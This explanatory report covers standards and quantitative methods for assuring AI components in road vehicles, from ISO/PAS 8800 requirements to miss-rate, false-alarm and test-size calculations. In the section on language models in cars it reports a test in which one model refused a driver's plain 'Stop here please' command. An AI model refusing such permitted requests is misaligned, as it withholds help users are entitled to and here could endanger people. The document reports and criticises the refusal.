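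Standards take years to develop. Salay and colleagues described the gaps in ISO 26262 in 2017, but ISO did not publish its specification for artificial intelligence (AI) in vehicles until December 2024, more than six years after the Tempe collision. Gaps in standards also cause delay. BSI, the British standards body, notes in a project proposal that industries find it harder to adopt AI because existing functional safety standards do not fully cover it.

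ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for its 172-page specification. For manufacturers, this is trivial compared with the cost of collecting data, but it may deter a student or a local journalist. Outsiders also need the developer's evidence to judge a system's safety. The safety argument for SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake, is public, but a commercial manufacturer may show its own only to an assessor. In that case, the public benefits from a common method through assessors and authorities, and how much it benefits depends on their independence.

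### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS), a form ISO uses for guidance that an industry needs before a full standard is ready. According to ISO's catalogue, it applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning. It covers how AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside detector, can affect the vehicle's safety, but not how to develop those outside systems.

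The specification extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also covers some functions that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It gives developers principles for building a safety argument for their own project. It does not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because, according to ISO, the applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast.

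ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. For the braking car, engineers must already have identified and rated the hazard. Their work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins when they assign part of the resulting safety requirement to the detector. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 still covers ordinary components, even a conventional program that prepares images for the network.

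### Deriving requirements

Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this step on the hands-off driving feature discussed earlier, whose learned component must judge whether a road is suitable. The starting requirement is only that the car use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The engineers refine it by considering the properties a safe model needs, the results of safety analysis, known weaknesses, and measures inside and outside the car. They arrive at nine requirements, including these:

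| Source of the requirement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Less than 1% loss of accuracy with GPS errors of up to 5 metres, moderate camera noise, and light to moderate bad weather |
| Reliability | At least 99% correct by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | No more than 2% difference in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads |
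| Safety analysis | A confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, the car requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds |
| Known weaknesses | A check of camera calibration and GPS accuracy every ten minutes |
| Measures outside the car | A map update at least every 24 hours |

The figures are illustrative and would still need a lot of work, because the two halves of the requirement allow very different numbers of errors. At five classifications a second, the component makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the stricter half allows only one, which means an accuracy of about 99.9994%.

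The confidence threshold needs similar care. A score is calibrated if judgements scored 0.80 are correct 80% of the time. According to the National Academies report, this calibration is necessary for any component whose uncertainty guides decisions. Even with perfect calibration, a car that keeps operating at a score of 0.80 has a one in five chance of being outside its domain.

Abbaspour and colleagues propose comparing test results with a target for the whole vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and raising the threshold to 0.85 if the risk is too high. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours equals one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, at most one in 1,000 of these errors may lead to an undesired event. The requirement on the component is therefore useful only together with evidence about the driver and the rest of the car.

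### Choosing an architecture and specifying the data

Engineers next choose the kind of model and the components around it. They can make a model's task easier by restricting the operating conditions, adding a second kind of sensor or algorithm, or installing redundant components. In the hands-off example, the car combines GPS, camera and radar data at least ten times a second. When one source supplies no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the system reweights the sources.

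Engineers often have to return from this stage to the previous one. Skoglund and colleagues list the usual reasons: suitable data are hard to find, the model does not generalise to new conditions, or the evidence is too weak to support the claim. The team must then revise the requirement or the design of the whole vehicle, not just retrain the model.

The National Academies report recommends giving each learned component its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. But the detector also makes errors. A network learns only the features that help it separate the classes it knows, so one that tells cars from bicycles by their width might not flag a horse-drawn cart as wide as a car.

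Since the data serve as the specification, ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets a life cycle of their own. For the pedestrian detector it might run as follows:

1. Safety analysis: engineers ask which gaps in the data could cause harm, and find too few people in dark clothing at night.
2. Requirements: they state how many such images they need, and at what distances and light levels.
3. Design: they decide where, when and with which cameras to collect the images, and how to label them.
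4. Implementation: they collect and label the images.
5. Verification: they check that the collection meets the stated requirements.
6. Validation: they check that it suits the roads and people the car will actually meet.
7. Maintenance: they update it when conditions change, for example when electric scooters become common.

Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement must link to its data requirements in both directions. Engineers investigating why a model failed to detect a pedestrian can then find the relevant images, and a team that replaces some images can find every requirement the change might affect.

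### Testing, safety analysis and the assurance argument

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers verify the AI system on its own and then validate it in the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues recommend combining several methods, because each finds different errors. Statistical tests estimate error rates. Gradient-based searches use the model's internal calculations to find inputs likely to make it fail, and experts add cases from their knowledge of the field. Simulation can supply situations too rare or dangerous to stage, as long as engineers check the simulated data against real data.

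Testing must also check whether a model gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies report suggests altering parts of the input that should not affect the output. If a detector stops detecting a pedestrian when only the wall behind her changes, it was relying partly on the background.

Engineers can adapt established safety analysis techniques. Fault tree analysis traces a harm back to its possible causes, while failure mode and effects analysis traces a component's failure forward to its effects. After a failed test, engineers estimate how dangerous the error is, look for its root cause, and change the requirement, the data, the model or the development process. The difficulty that Burton acknowledged complicates the search for a root cause.

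The results are used in the assurance argument, or safety case, which connects a safety claim to its evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses this argument before the technical steps, so that a team knows from the start what evidence it will need. An annex contains an example structure, and the University of York's AMLAS method offers another. The argument may combine numerical targets with qualitative reasons. The specification sets no thresholds, so the developer proposes the targets, and an assessor has to judge both whether they are strict enough and whether the product meets them.

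The specification covers work after release, including collecting data from the field, re-evaluating the assurance argument at intervals, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it returns to use. The National Academies report gives the example of a new kind of vehicle appearing on the roads. Developers must collect images of it, retrain the perception system, and adjust the path planning to suit the way it moves. Testing the system only on the new vehicle would not be enough, because retraining can also change how the network handles familiar objects.

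### A battery gauge assessed under two standards

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied part of this process to an electric car's battery. The car has to estimate the battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains, from measurements such as voltage, current and temperature. The relation between these measurements and the state of charge changes as the battery ages. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can then overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

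The team used a published neural network that reads 300 successive sets of measurements and returns one estimate. They added a conventional monitor, which checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate if it might lead to overheating. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. For the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262, such as a signal stuck at one value or offset from the true one, the team assigned countermeasures to the monitor or the network. A network needs safety requirements of its own unless a monitor can catch all its dangerous failures, and this monitor handles only some of them.

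They then tested the network with corrupted inputs. Each measurement was 64 binary digits long. In each run, the team fixed one digit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with those from clean data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. When digits were stuck at 0, the temperature data were the most distorted but affected the estimates least, so ranking the faults by data distortion alone would have given the wrong order.

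The effect also depended on the battery's charge. Fixing the eleventh digit of the voltage at 1 disturbed the estimates only below about 44% charge, so a test on a well-charged battery would have missed this fault.

The program scaled all measurements to between 0 and 1. For scaled values above 0.25, fixing the eleventh or twelfth digit at 1 either changes nothing or raises the value to at least 1, where a monitor can catch it with a simple range check. Fixing one of digits 3 to 10 at 0 divides the value by at least 16 but leaves it within the range. To catch that fault, the monitor would have to compare the measurement with earlier ones or with another sensor.

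The case study is far from a complete safety case. The network's training data covered six discharge cycles and no charging, although overcharging is the main hazard. The team did not set a maximum acceptable error for the estimates, so the network could neither pass nor fail. They also left evaluating the monitor to future work.

### Standards for other products and for whole vehicles

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies to any industry, so it is relevant to the sensor above the workshop saw, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover. As a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements. It discusses using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions.

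The report sorts each application in two ways. The usage level describes the role of the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | A development tool, with or without automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
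| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The technology class describes how far existing methods can establish safety. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs more than those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. The person detector above the saw would be at level A1, and a deep network could at best be in Class II. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in Class I, which gives developers a reason to prefer the simpler model where it works well enough. ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these labels explicitly, but its guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C.

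UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers the safety case for a complete autonomous product rather than its AI alone. According to the National Academies report, developers use it to document design decisions, risk assessments, tests and countermeasures, and must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The third edition, in 2023, added autonomous trucks.

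ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of automated driving systems at the vehicle level, including the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A team building a driverless taxi might use ISO/TS 5083 for the vehicle, ISO/PAS 8800 for its pedestrian detector, and UL 4600 to organise the safety case.

### Revisions under way in 2026

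ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and a series of full international standards appears set to replace it. ISO received the proposal for Part 1, which defines the vocabulary and concepts, in March 2026, and registered Parts 1 and 2 on 7 October. Part 2, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is to contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts would cover particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so manufacturers will depend on the 2024 specification for some time.

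Two supporting reports may help them sooner. According to DIN, the German standards body, work on both began in June 2026. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* could supply worked examples, which are still scarce, and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* addresses the lack of agreed measures.

For other industries, ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will set requirements. DIN describes Part 1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards rather than a replacement. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, ended in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC records.

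These documents build on older standards. The National Academies cited the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 in 2025, and Skoglund and colleagues used the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

### Language models in vehicles

Some developers now want drivers to control a car by speaking to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply in text. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing standards can support a safety case for such a system. They tested Talk2Drive, a public research program that transcribes the driver's speech, passes the text to a language model, and turns the reply into a command for the car. They gave four models 30 spoken commands each, ten for highways, ten for intersections and ten for parking. The tests ran on a laptop, not in a moving car.

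| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 63% |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres during the shortest mean delay and almost 1.5 kilometres during the longest single delay. These delays rule out this configuration for urgent manoeuvres. The paper concludes that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for vehicles, but that is broader than its evidence, which comes from two preview versions from one company. The team abandoned its test of the second version because it was too slow.

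The agreement rates are weak evidence about safety because the keyword rules were sometimes wrong. The rules matched "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, and all four models produced the same command. Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a message that it could not assist with the request. The other three models stopped, but one correct answer from each does not show that they always would. In another run, the speech recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system changed to the left lane. Feakins and colleagues present these cases to show that such failures can happen and do not use them to estimate how often.

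The refusal illustrates a problem that ISO/PAS 8800 discusses under value alignment, which means that a system's behaviour matches human values and its users' intent. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse some requests for safety reasons, but refusing to stop a car is dangerous. The specification suggests adversarial and robustness testing, ethical frameworks, specifying values, and training with a model of human preferences. Feakins and colleagues find these measures incomplete for language models. A car maker can test a purchased model and give it written instructions, but such instructions remain unproven in safety-critical use, and retraining is expensive and usually controlled by the supplier.

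The dataset life cycle is an even bigger problem because it assumes that a developer can specify the training data, inspect them and link them to safety requirements. A car maker that buys access to a closed general-purpose model did not choose the data and cannot see them. The paper's safety argument for delayed steering therefore relies more on selecting the model, testing it in the vehicle and monitoring its output. The monitoring branch of the argument is unfinished because it is still unclear how a monitor would detect an unsafe reply in time.

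## From model accuracy to the risk borne by users

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no thresholds, so a developer has to decide how many errors a learned component may make. This requires converting a test result, such as a 2% miss rate, into an estimate of how many people will be hurt. A better estimate comes from starting with the occasions when somebody needs the detector and tracing how misses on those occasions lead to injuries than from multiplying errors per image by images per hour. The multiplication is quicker, but it gives alarming results for every existing classifier.

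### Counting errors per hour

A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. The hypothetical pedestrian detector described earlier was right on 98.95% of its test images. At the same 1.05% error rate, it would give 378 wrong answers an hour, or about one every ten seconds.

Lohn's required accuracy of 0.99999997, mentioned earlier, comes from running this calculation in the other direction, starting from a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours:

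$$\text{permitted error rate} = \frac{1}{1{,}000 \times 36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-8}$$

Lohn takes this lenient limit from the lowest level in aviation. His approximate limits for cars are far stricter:

| Limit | Hours per failure | Images per error, at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level in aviation | 1,000 | 36 million |
| ASIL A | 1 million | 36 billion |
| ASIL D | 100 million | 3.6 trillion |

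A classifier that errs on one image in 100 could meet the aviation limit only if it processed one image every ten hours. Goldman and Tsotsos compare the same error rate with a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours. Even a detector with a tenth of the errors would give 38 wrong answers an hour.

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth also conclude, in *Safety-critical computer vision* (2023), a survey of methods for deceiving image classifiers and defending them, that modern neural networks "consistently fail to meet established safety-critical standards by a wide margin". Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), explains the reasoning. The researchers altered images to cause errors, measured how often the classifiers failed, and treated the result as an upper bound on the failure rate in actual use.

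An upper bound above the limit does not show that the true rate is above it, so the attacks alone cannot support the conclusion. The ordinary error rates of image classifiers do support it if every wrong answer counts as a failure. However, Meyers calculates failure rates in an unusual way, dividing the number of errors by the time the computer needs to process the images or, for altered images, to create them. A computer twice as fast would double the failure rate for unaltered images without putting anyone in more danger. The thesis also states its limits per year but uses the same powers of ten as the hourly bands in IEC 61508, which, taken literally, makes each limit 8,760 times stricter. The claim of a wide margin is right about the number of wrong answers, but that number is not a measure of the danger to a person in front of a car.

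### Why wrong answers are a poor measure of danger

Most detection errors involve objects that the car could never hit. In *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi criticize the usual measures for giving every object the same weight, although it matters most that a detector does not miss objects on a collision course. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues would judge a pedestrian detector mainly on people ahead of the car, at 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres. They chose these ranges because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h.

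Restricting the count in this way may raise the miss rate above the average, because the people who matter most can be harder to detect. Someone who steps out from behind a parked van, for example, is close and in the car's path but partly hidden. The car can also endanger a person it has detected, through errors that a count of misses leaves out. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats a position error of about 1 metre as critical because it can place an object in the wrong lane, and a wrong speed estimate can make the car keep too short a distance.

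A car also rarely acts on a single image. Si and colleagues consider a detector that finds 90.2% of people and a rule that accepts a person who appears in at least two of three images. If the errors are independent, the rule finds 97.3%:

$$0.902^3 + 3 \times 0.902^2 \times 0.098 = 0.973$$

The calculation is correct, but both of its inputs are doubtful. The 90.2% figure is an average precision, which summarises the balance between misses and false alarms across many thresholds, not the probability of detecting a given person. Successive images also resemble one another, so the detector may repeat its mistakes. If it always gave the same answer for all three images, the vote would leave the figure at 90.2%.

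Other safeguards can act when the detector fails. Lohn points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent ASIL B components. A developer can also keep the car out of snow or give a human the chance to intervene. Lohn's comparison therefore does not rule out a safe car with an unreliable classifier, but someone has to show that the safeguards work.

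The hourly limits raise the problem mentioned earlier, that engineers cannot quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, believe that functional safety standards currently prohibit software requirements that include an explicit probability of failure. They still propose measuring a learned component's rate of dangerous failures as one way to bring it closer to those standards.

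Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defends the use of probabilities. He explains that civil aviation engineers have so far allocated numerical safety limits only to hardware and relied on a rigorous development process for software. For a trained network, he proposes a failure probability that, like Burton's definition of acceptable safety, adds up the probabilities of the inputs the network gets wrong.

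This reply is convincing as long as nobody mistakes the result for a property of the network. The probability depends on the operational profile, the frequencies with which different inputs occur in use, so it changes when the car moves to a rainier city. An hourly failure rate can therefore reasonably describe the risk from a learned component, but a low rate does not prove that its developers worked as rigorously as a given SIL or ASIL demands.

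### Following a missed demand to an injury

Developers often have figures for the whole car and for the classifier but no argument that connects them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found an example in an earlier template for safety cases. Its sample claims included that an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not explain how a change in the recognition rate would affect the crash rate.

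A simple chain of four factors can make the connection:

$$R = D \times m \times s \times h$$

$R$ is the number of injuries per hour of use. $D$ is the number of demands per hour. The other factors are probabilities: $m$ that the detector misses a demand, $s$ that every other safeguard then fails too, and $h$ that somebody is injured as a result. With invented figures for a car whose driver is supposed to watch the road, it might look like this:

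| Step | Assumed frequency | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person enters the car's path, and the car must brake | Once in 100 hours | $10^{-2}$ |
| The detector misses the person | 1 demand in 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ |
| The driver does not brake in time either | 1 miss in 100 | $10^{-7}$ |
| The person is injured | 1 case in 2 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

This car would injure somebody once in 20 million hours, even though it could easily produce 378 wrong outputs an hour. Hardly any of those outputs would occur when the car needs to brake, last long enough to prevent braking, and go unnoticed by the driver.

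The first two factors are familiar from conventional safety engineering. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes equipment that needs protection no more than once a year, which is roughly $10^{-4}$ times an hour. A protection system at SIL 4 fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives at most one unprotected failure in 10,000 years, or $10^{-8}$ an hour, which is also the upper limit for SIL 4 in the hourly column of the SIL table. The table's two columns therefore agree at this demand rate.

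Each factor can change the risk as much as the classifier does, so the miss rate alone doesn't determine whether the car is safe. If the car has no driver and no other safeguard, $s$ is 1 and the risk is 100 times higher with the same detector. The risk is also 100 times higher if the car operates on a street outside a school, where it must brake for somebody once an hour.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability applies to the cases that remain after the previous step. The driver may overlook 1 person in 100 in general, but the people the detector misses are often in the dark or behind rain on the windscreen, where drivers also do worse. If the driver overlooks 1 in 5 of those people, the risk is 20 times the figure in the table. Drivers also pay less attention when a car usually brakes for them, as the operator did in Tempe, so a better detector can make $s$ worse.

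Salay and colleagues developed a more detailed version of the chain called ISCaP, a template for the part of a safety case that links the car to its perception component. It starts from a situation in which a particular wrong action by the car would cause a crash, such as waiting to turn left while another vehicle approaches. Analysis and experiments must then establish which sequences of errors would make the car turn too early. The car might miss the approaching vehicle in several successive images, or overestimate its distance. For each such pattern, the safety case limits how often the situation occurs, how often the pattern of errors occurs in it, and how often the two together end in a crash.

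The car's total risk from perception errors can stay below a limit only if the list of patterns is complete, and ISCaP requires a separate argument that it is. The template also assumes that all other components work as designed. Its main practical advantage is that it separates the analysis of how the car moves from the analysis of the detector's errors. If developers replace the detector, they need new error rates but can keep much of the rest.

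### A miss rate derived from a safety limit

Pai works backwards through part of such a chain, from a limit on the system to a limit on each image. His example is a taxiing aircraft. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network searches the images for signs marking areas that aircraft must not enter. Once software has confirmed a sign, the system warns the crew. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the warning is an additional layer of protection.

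The safety assessment rates a failure of the warning as minor, which in aviation permits a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier analysis of the same system used a fault tree to allocate part of this allowance to missed signs, and arrived at 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so the limit for each encounter with a sign is half of that:

$$q = 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

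The system has 12 images in which to recognise each sign. The network must detect signs up to 85 metres away, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s). By a rough calculation, at top speed the aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds a pilot needs to react and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at ten a second.

The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If $p$ is the probability of a miss in one image, and if the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

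$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the $i$ images in which they occur. The sum is almost exactly $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at $p = 0.124$, so the highest miss rate that meets the limit is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which lowers the probability of missing a sign to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit. The margin between 10% and 12.4% allows for the difference between a test result and the network's true miss rate.

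A network that fails on one image in ten thus appears good enough for a system that may fail on only one sign in 5,000. Comparing the network's 90% success rate directly with the limit would have ruled it out. The permitted miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, a system that required 7 detections could tolerate a miss rate of only about 8%, while one that required 5 could tolerate about 17%. Requiring fewer detections would also cause the system to confirm more signs that are not there.

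Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7% for each series of 12 images. He obtains it by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses, 1.2, and dividing by 12. This requirement is hard to apply as written because a network with a miss rate of exactly 10% would exceed the ratio in about one series in nine, nearly always without missing the sign altogether. The ratio can serve as a warning that a network is getting worse, but not as a strict limit on every series.

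The derivation assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive intact, and that nothing else in view resembles a sign. It also leaves out false confirmations, and Pai acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. The largest simplification is the assumption that the 12 images are independent.

### When the misses come together

At top speed the aircraft moves only about 1.5 metres between images, so if low sun hides a sign in one, it will probably hide it in the next. Pai concedes that his images are not independent, but replies that the binomial formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify them with realistic series of images.

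It is easy to see how much depends on that verification. Suppose that in 1% of encounters the sign is dirty or in glare, and the network misses it in 60% of images. In all other encounters it misses 9.5% of images, so the average is still 10%. In the difficult encounters, the network misses the sign 7 or more times out of 12 with a probability of 66.5%. The share of all signs missed is then

$$0.01 \times 0.665 + 0.99 \times 0.00004 \approx 0.0067$$

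or about 0.67%, which is some 33 times the limit. Over 99% of the missed signs come from the 1% of difficult encounters. To stay within the limit, the network could afford such conditions in only about 1 encounter in 4,400.

Other arrangements of the same number of misses give still more varied results:

| How the misses are distributed | Average miss rate per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
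| Independently, at the same rate for every sign | 10% | 0.005% |
| 60% of images in 1% of encounters, 9.5% in the rest | 10% | 0.67% |
| Every image of one sign in ten, no image of the others | 10% | 10% |
| The first image of every sign, and the second image of one sign in five | 10% | 0% |

The limit is 0.02%. If we know only that a network's average miss rate is 10%, we can't tell whether it is adequate or 500 times as dangerous as the limit allows.

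Pai's defence holds only because one of his requirements is the original limit on missed signs. Engineers will discover the problem in the second and third rows if they test whole encounters against that limit, but not if they test only the miss rate per image, because all four networks meet the per-image requirement. The 10% figure is a useful early target for the people who train the network, but meeting it does not show that the system meets its safety limit.

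Simulated driving supports the same conclusion. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests in which an automated car followed another vehicle while its perception system sometimes lost sight of that vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of images with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. The 75% figure may not hold outside these simulations, but the finding shows that developers need to record how long misses last as well as how many there are.

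*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of how missed detections can lead to a crash. A car approaches another that has stopped. A tracker, a program that remembers earlier detections, retains the stopped car when the detector misses it. The tracker drops the stopped car after 9 misses in a row, and after 5 more, or 14 in total, a collision is unavoidable. If the detector missed the stopped car in 10% of images independently, the probability of missing it in any given 14 in a row would be $10^{-14}$. In conditions where it misses 60%, the probability is about 1 in 1,300, even if the misses are otherwise independent.

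The remedy is to estimate the miss rate separately for each kind of condition. In ISCaP, Salay and colleagues divide the limit for each pattern of errors among the conditions that affect perception, and for each condition they ask how often it occurs and how often the pattern occurs in it. Dirty signs in low sun would be treated as a separate condition. The method does not protect against a difficult condition that nobody thought to separate.

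### The harm from false alarms

A false alarm can happen at any moment of driving because it does not require a demand, such as a person in the car's path. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% that examines 36,000 images of an empty road in an hour would falsely report a person about 360 times. If one report triggered the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily every ten seconds on average. Requiring 6 reports in 12 successive images would reduce this to about once in 30,000 hours if the errors were independent, but they seldom are. For example, a life-size picture of a person on a bus shelter looks like a person in every image.

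Researchers disagree about how serious false alarms are. Si and colleagues link misses to pedestrian safety and false alarms to passenger comfort, although they mention unnecessary emergency braking. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* likewise treats "ghost" objects as a matter of comfort and not as safety-critical. This is reasonable if the car reacts gently, but not if it brakes hard in dense traffic. Lohn's examples of ASIL D include some types of hard braking.

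As with misses, the risk from false alarms can be calculated by multiplying rates and probabilities, here the rate of needless hard braking and the probability that it injures somebody. Suppose the car in the earlier example brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 hours, and that one in 100 of these events injures a person in the car behind. The result is $10^{-6}$ injuries an hour, 20 times as many as the car causes by missing pedestrians.

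The developers might lower the detector's threshold, so that it misses half as many pedestrians but brakes needlessly 10% more often. This would prevent $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ injuries an hour and cause $10^{-7}$, four times as many. On the street outside the school, with 100 times as many demands, the same change would prevent 25 times as many injuries as it caused. The best threshold therefore depends on where people use the car, and to find it developers must consider needless braking as well as misses.

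A missed detection mainly endangers pedestrians, who did not choose to rely on the car, while needless braking endangers its passengers and the people behind it. A single injury total hides any shift of risk from one group to the other, so developers should report injuries for each group separately.

At the workshop saw, a false alarm itself only interrupts work. But if workers lose a minute every quarter of an hour to false alarms, they may disconnect the sensor and leave the saw with no protection. False alarms can therefore lead to the same injury as a missed detection.

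### One car and a million cars

A large fleet multiplies injuries just as it multiplies encounters with rare situations. Suppose that a car, together with its driver and all its safeguards, fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. Someone who drives it for 300 hours a year would expect such a failure once in about 33,000 years. If a manufacturer sells a million of these cars, the fleet has

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 300}{10{,}000{,}000} = 30$$

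dangerous failures a year, or one every 12 days. In the earlier example half of them cause an injury, so 15 people are hurt each year.

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person comes to harm in a given period. Population risk is the number of people the product is expected to harm in that period. A driver's individual risk hardly changes when the manufacturer sells more cars, but population risk grows with every sale. Pedestrians' individual risk also rises as the fleet grows, because they encounter other people's cars, and it is highest for those who walk most along busy roads.

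Safety authorities limit both kinds of risk. Goldman and Tsotsos cite British figures for workers in large industrial plants, whose risk of death should never exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, with a target of 1 in a million. For a nuclear reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people, the limit is 1 in 10 million a year. If the million cars were spread over a country of 50 million people and all 30 failures were fatal, 30 people would die each year, but the average individual risk would be 0.6 in a million, which would meet the target for plant workers.

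Meyers makes a similar point about products with many users. He suggests that a bare minimum standard might be one preventable death a year for every 10 million users, and warns that this would still mean thousands of accidents among billions of people. At that rate the number would be smaller, at 100 deaths a year for every billion users. Reaching thousands would require tens of billions of users, or a rate set per journey instead of per user. But 100 preventable deaths a year from one product is enough to support his argument.

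Whether 30 dangerous failures a year is too many depends partly on how many accidents would happen without the system. According to Meyers, American roads have fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year at an average of 50 km/h, cover 15 billion kilometres, so at that rate they would be involved in fewer than 150 fatal accidents a year. A system that prevented half of those accidents and caused 30 new ones would save lives overall, but if it prevented none, it would add to the total despite its low hourly failure rate.

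The figure of 30 is also an average, and the failures may not be spread evenly over the year. Lohn notes that differences between human operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing at once, but also make it impossible to test every operator in depth. By contrast, if a million cars run the same software, developers can test one copy thoroughly, but if it fails to recognise people in heavy snow, most of the year's failures could occur in a single week.

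## How much a test set can prove

A limit such as 2 missed signs in 10,000 encounters is useful only if developers can show that their system meets it. Testers cannot observe a failure probability directly, so they run trials, count the failures, and work out which probabilities fit that count. Stricter limits require more trials, and the strictest require far more than a developer can collect before release.

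### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on every trial and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If testers choose $n$ so that this probability is 5%, a system exactly at the limit has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, and a worse system has less. A failure-free test then shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$. The required number of trials is

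$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

The aircraft's sign detector has a limit of 2 in 10,000, so the rule requires about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. For a car limited to one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the rule requires 300 million hours without one. That would take one car about 34,000 years of continuous driving, or a hundred test cars about 340 years.

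Each trial must be a whole encounter, not a single image. The aircraft's camera takes 180,000 images in 15,000 encounters, but the same number of images of only a hundred signs would be much weaker evidence.

If the detector misses one sign, testers need about 23,700 encounters rather than 15,000 to show the same limit, and if it misses two, they need about 31,500. The test also rejects many good systems. A detector that misses signs at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a miss, so a system must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

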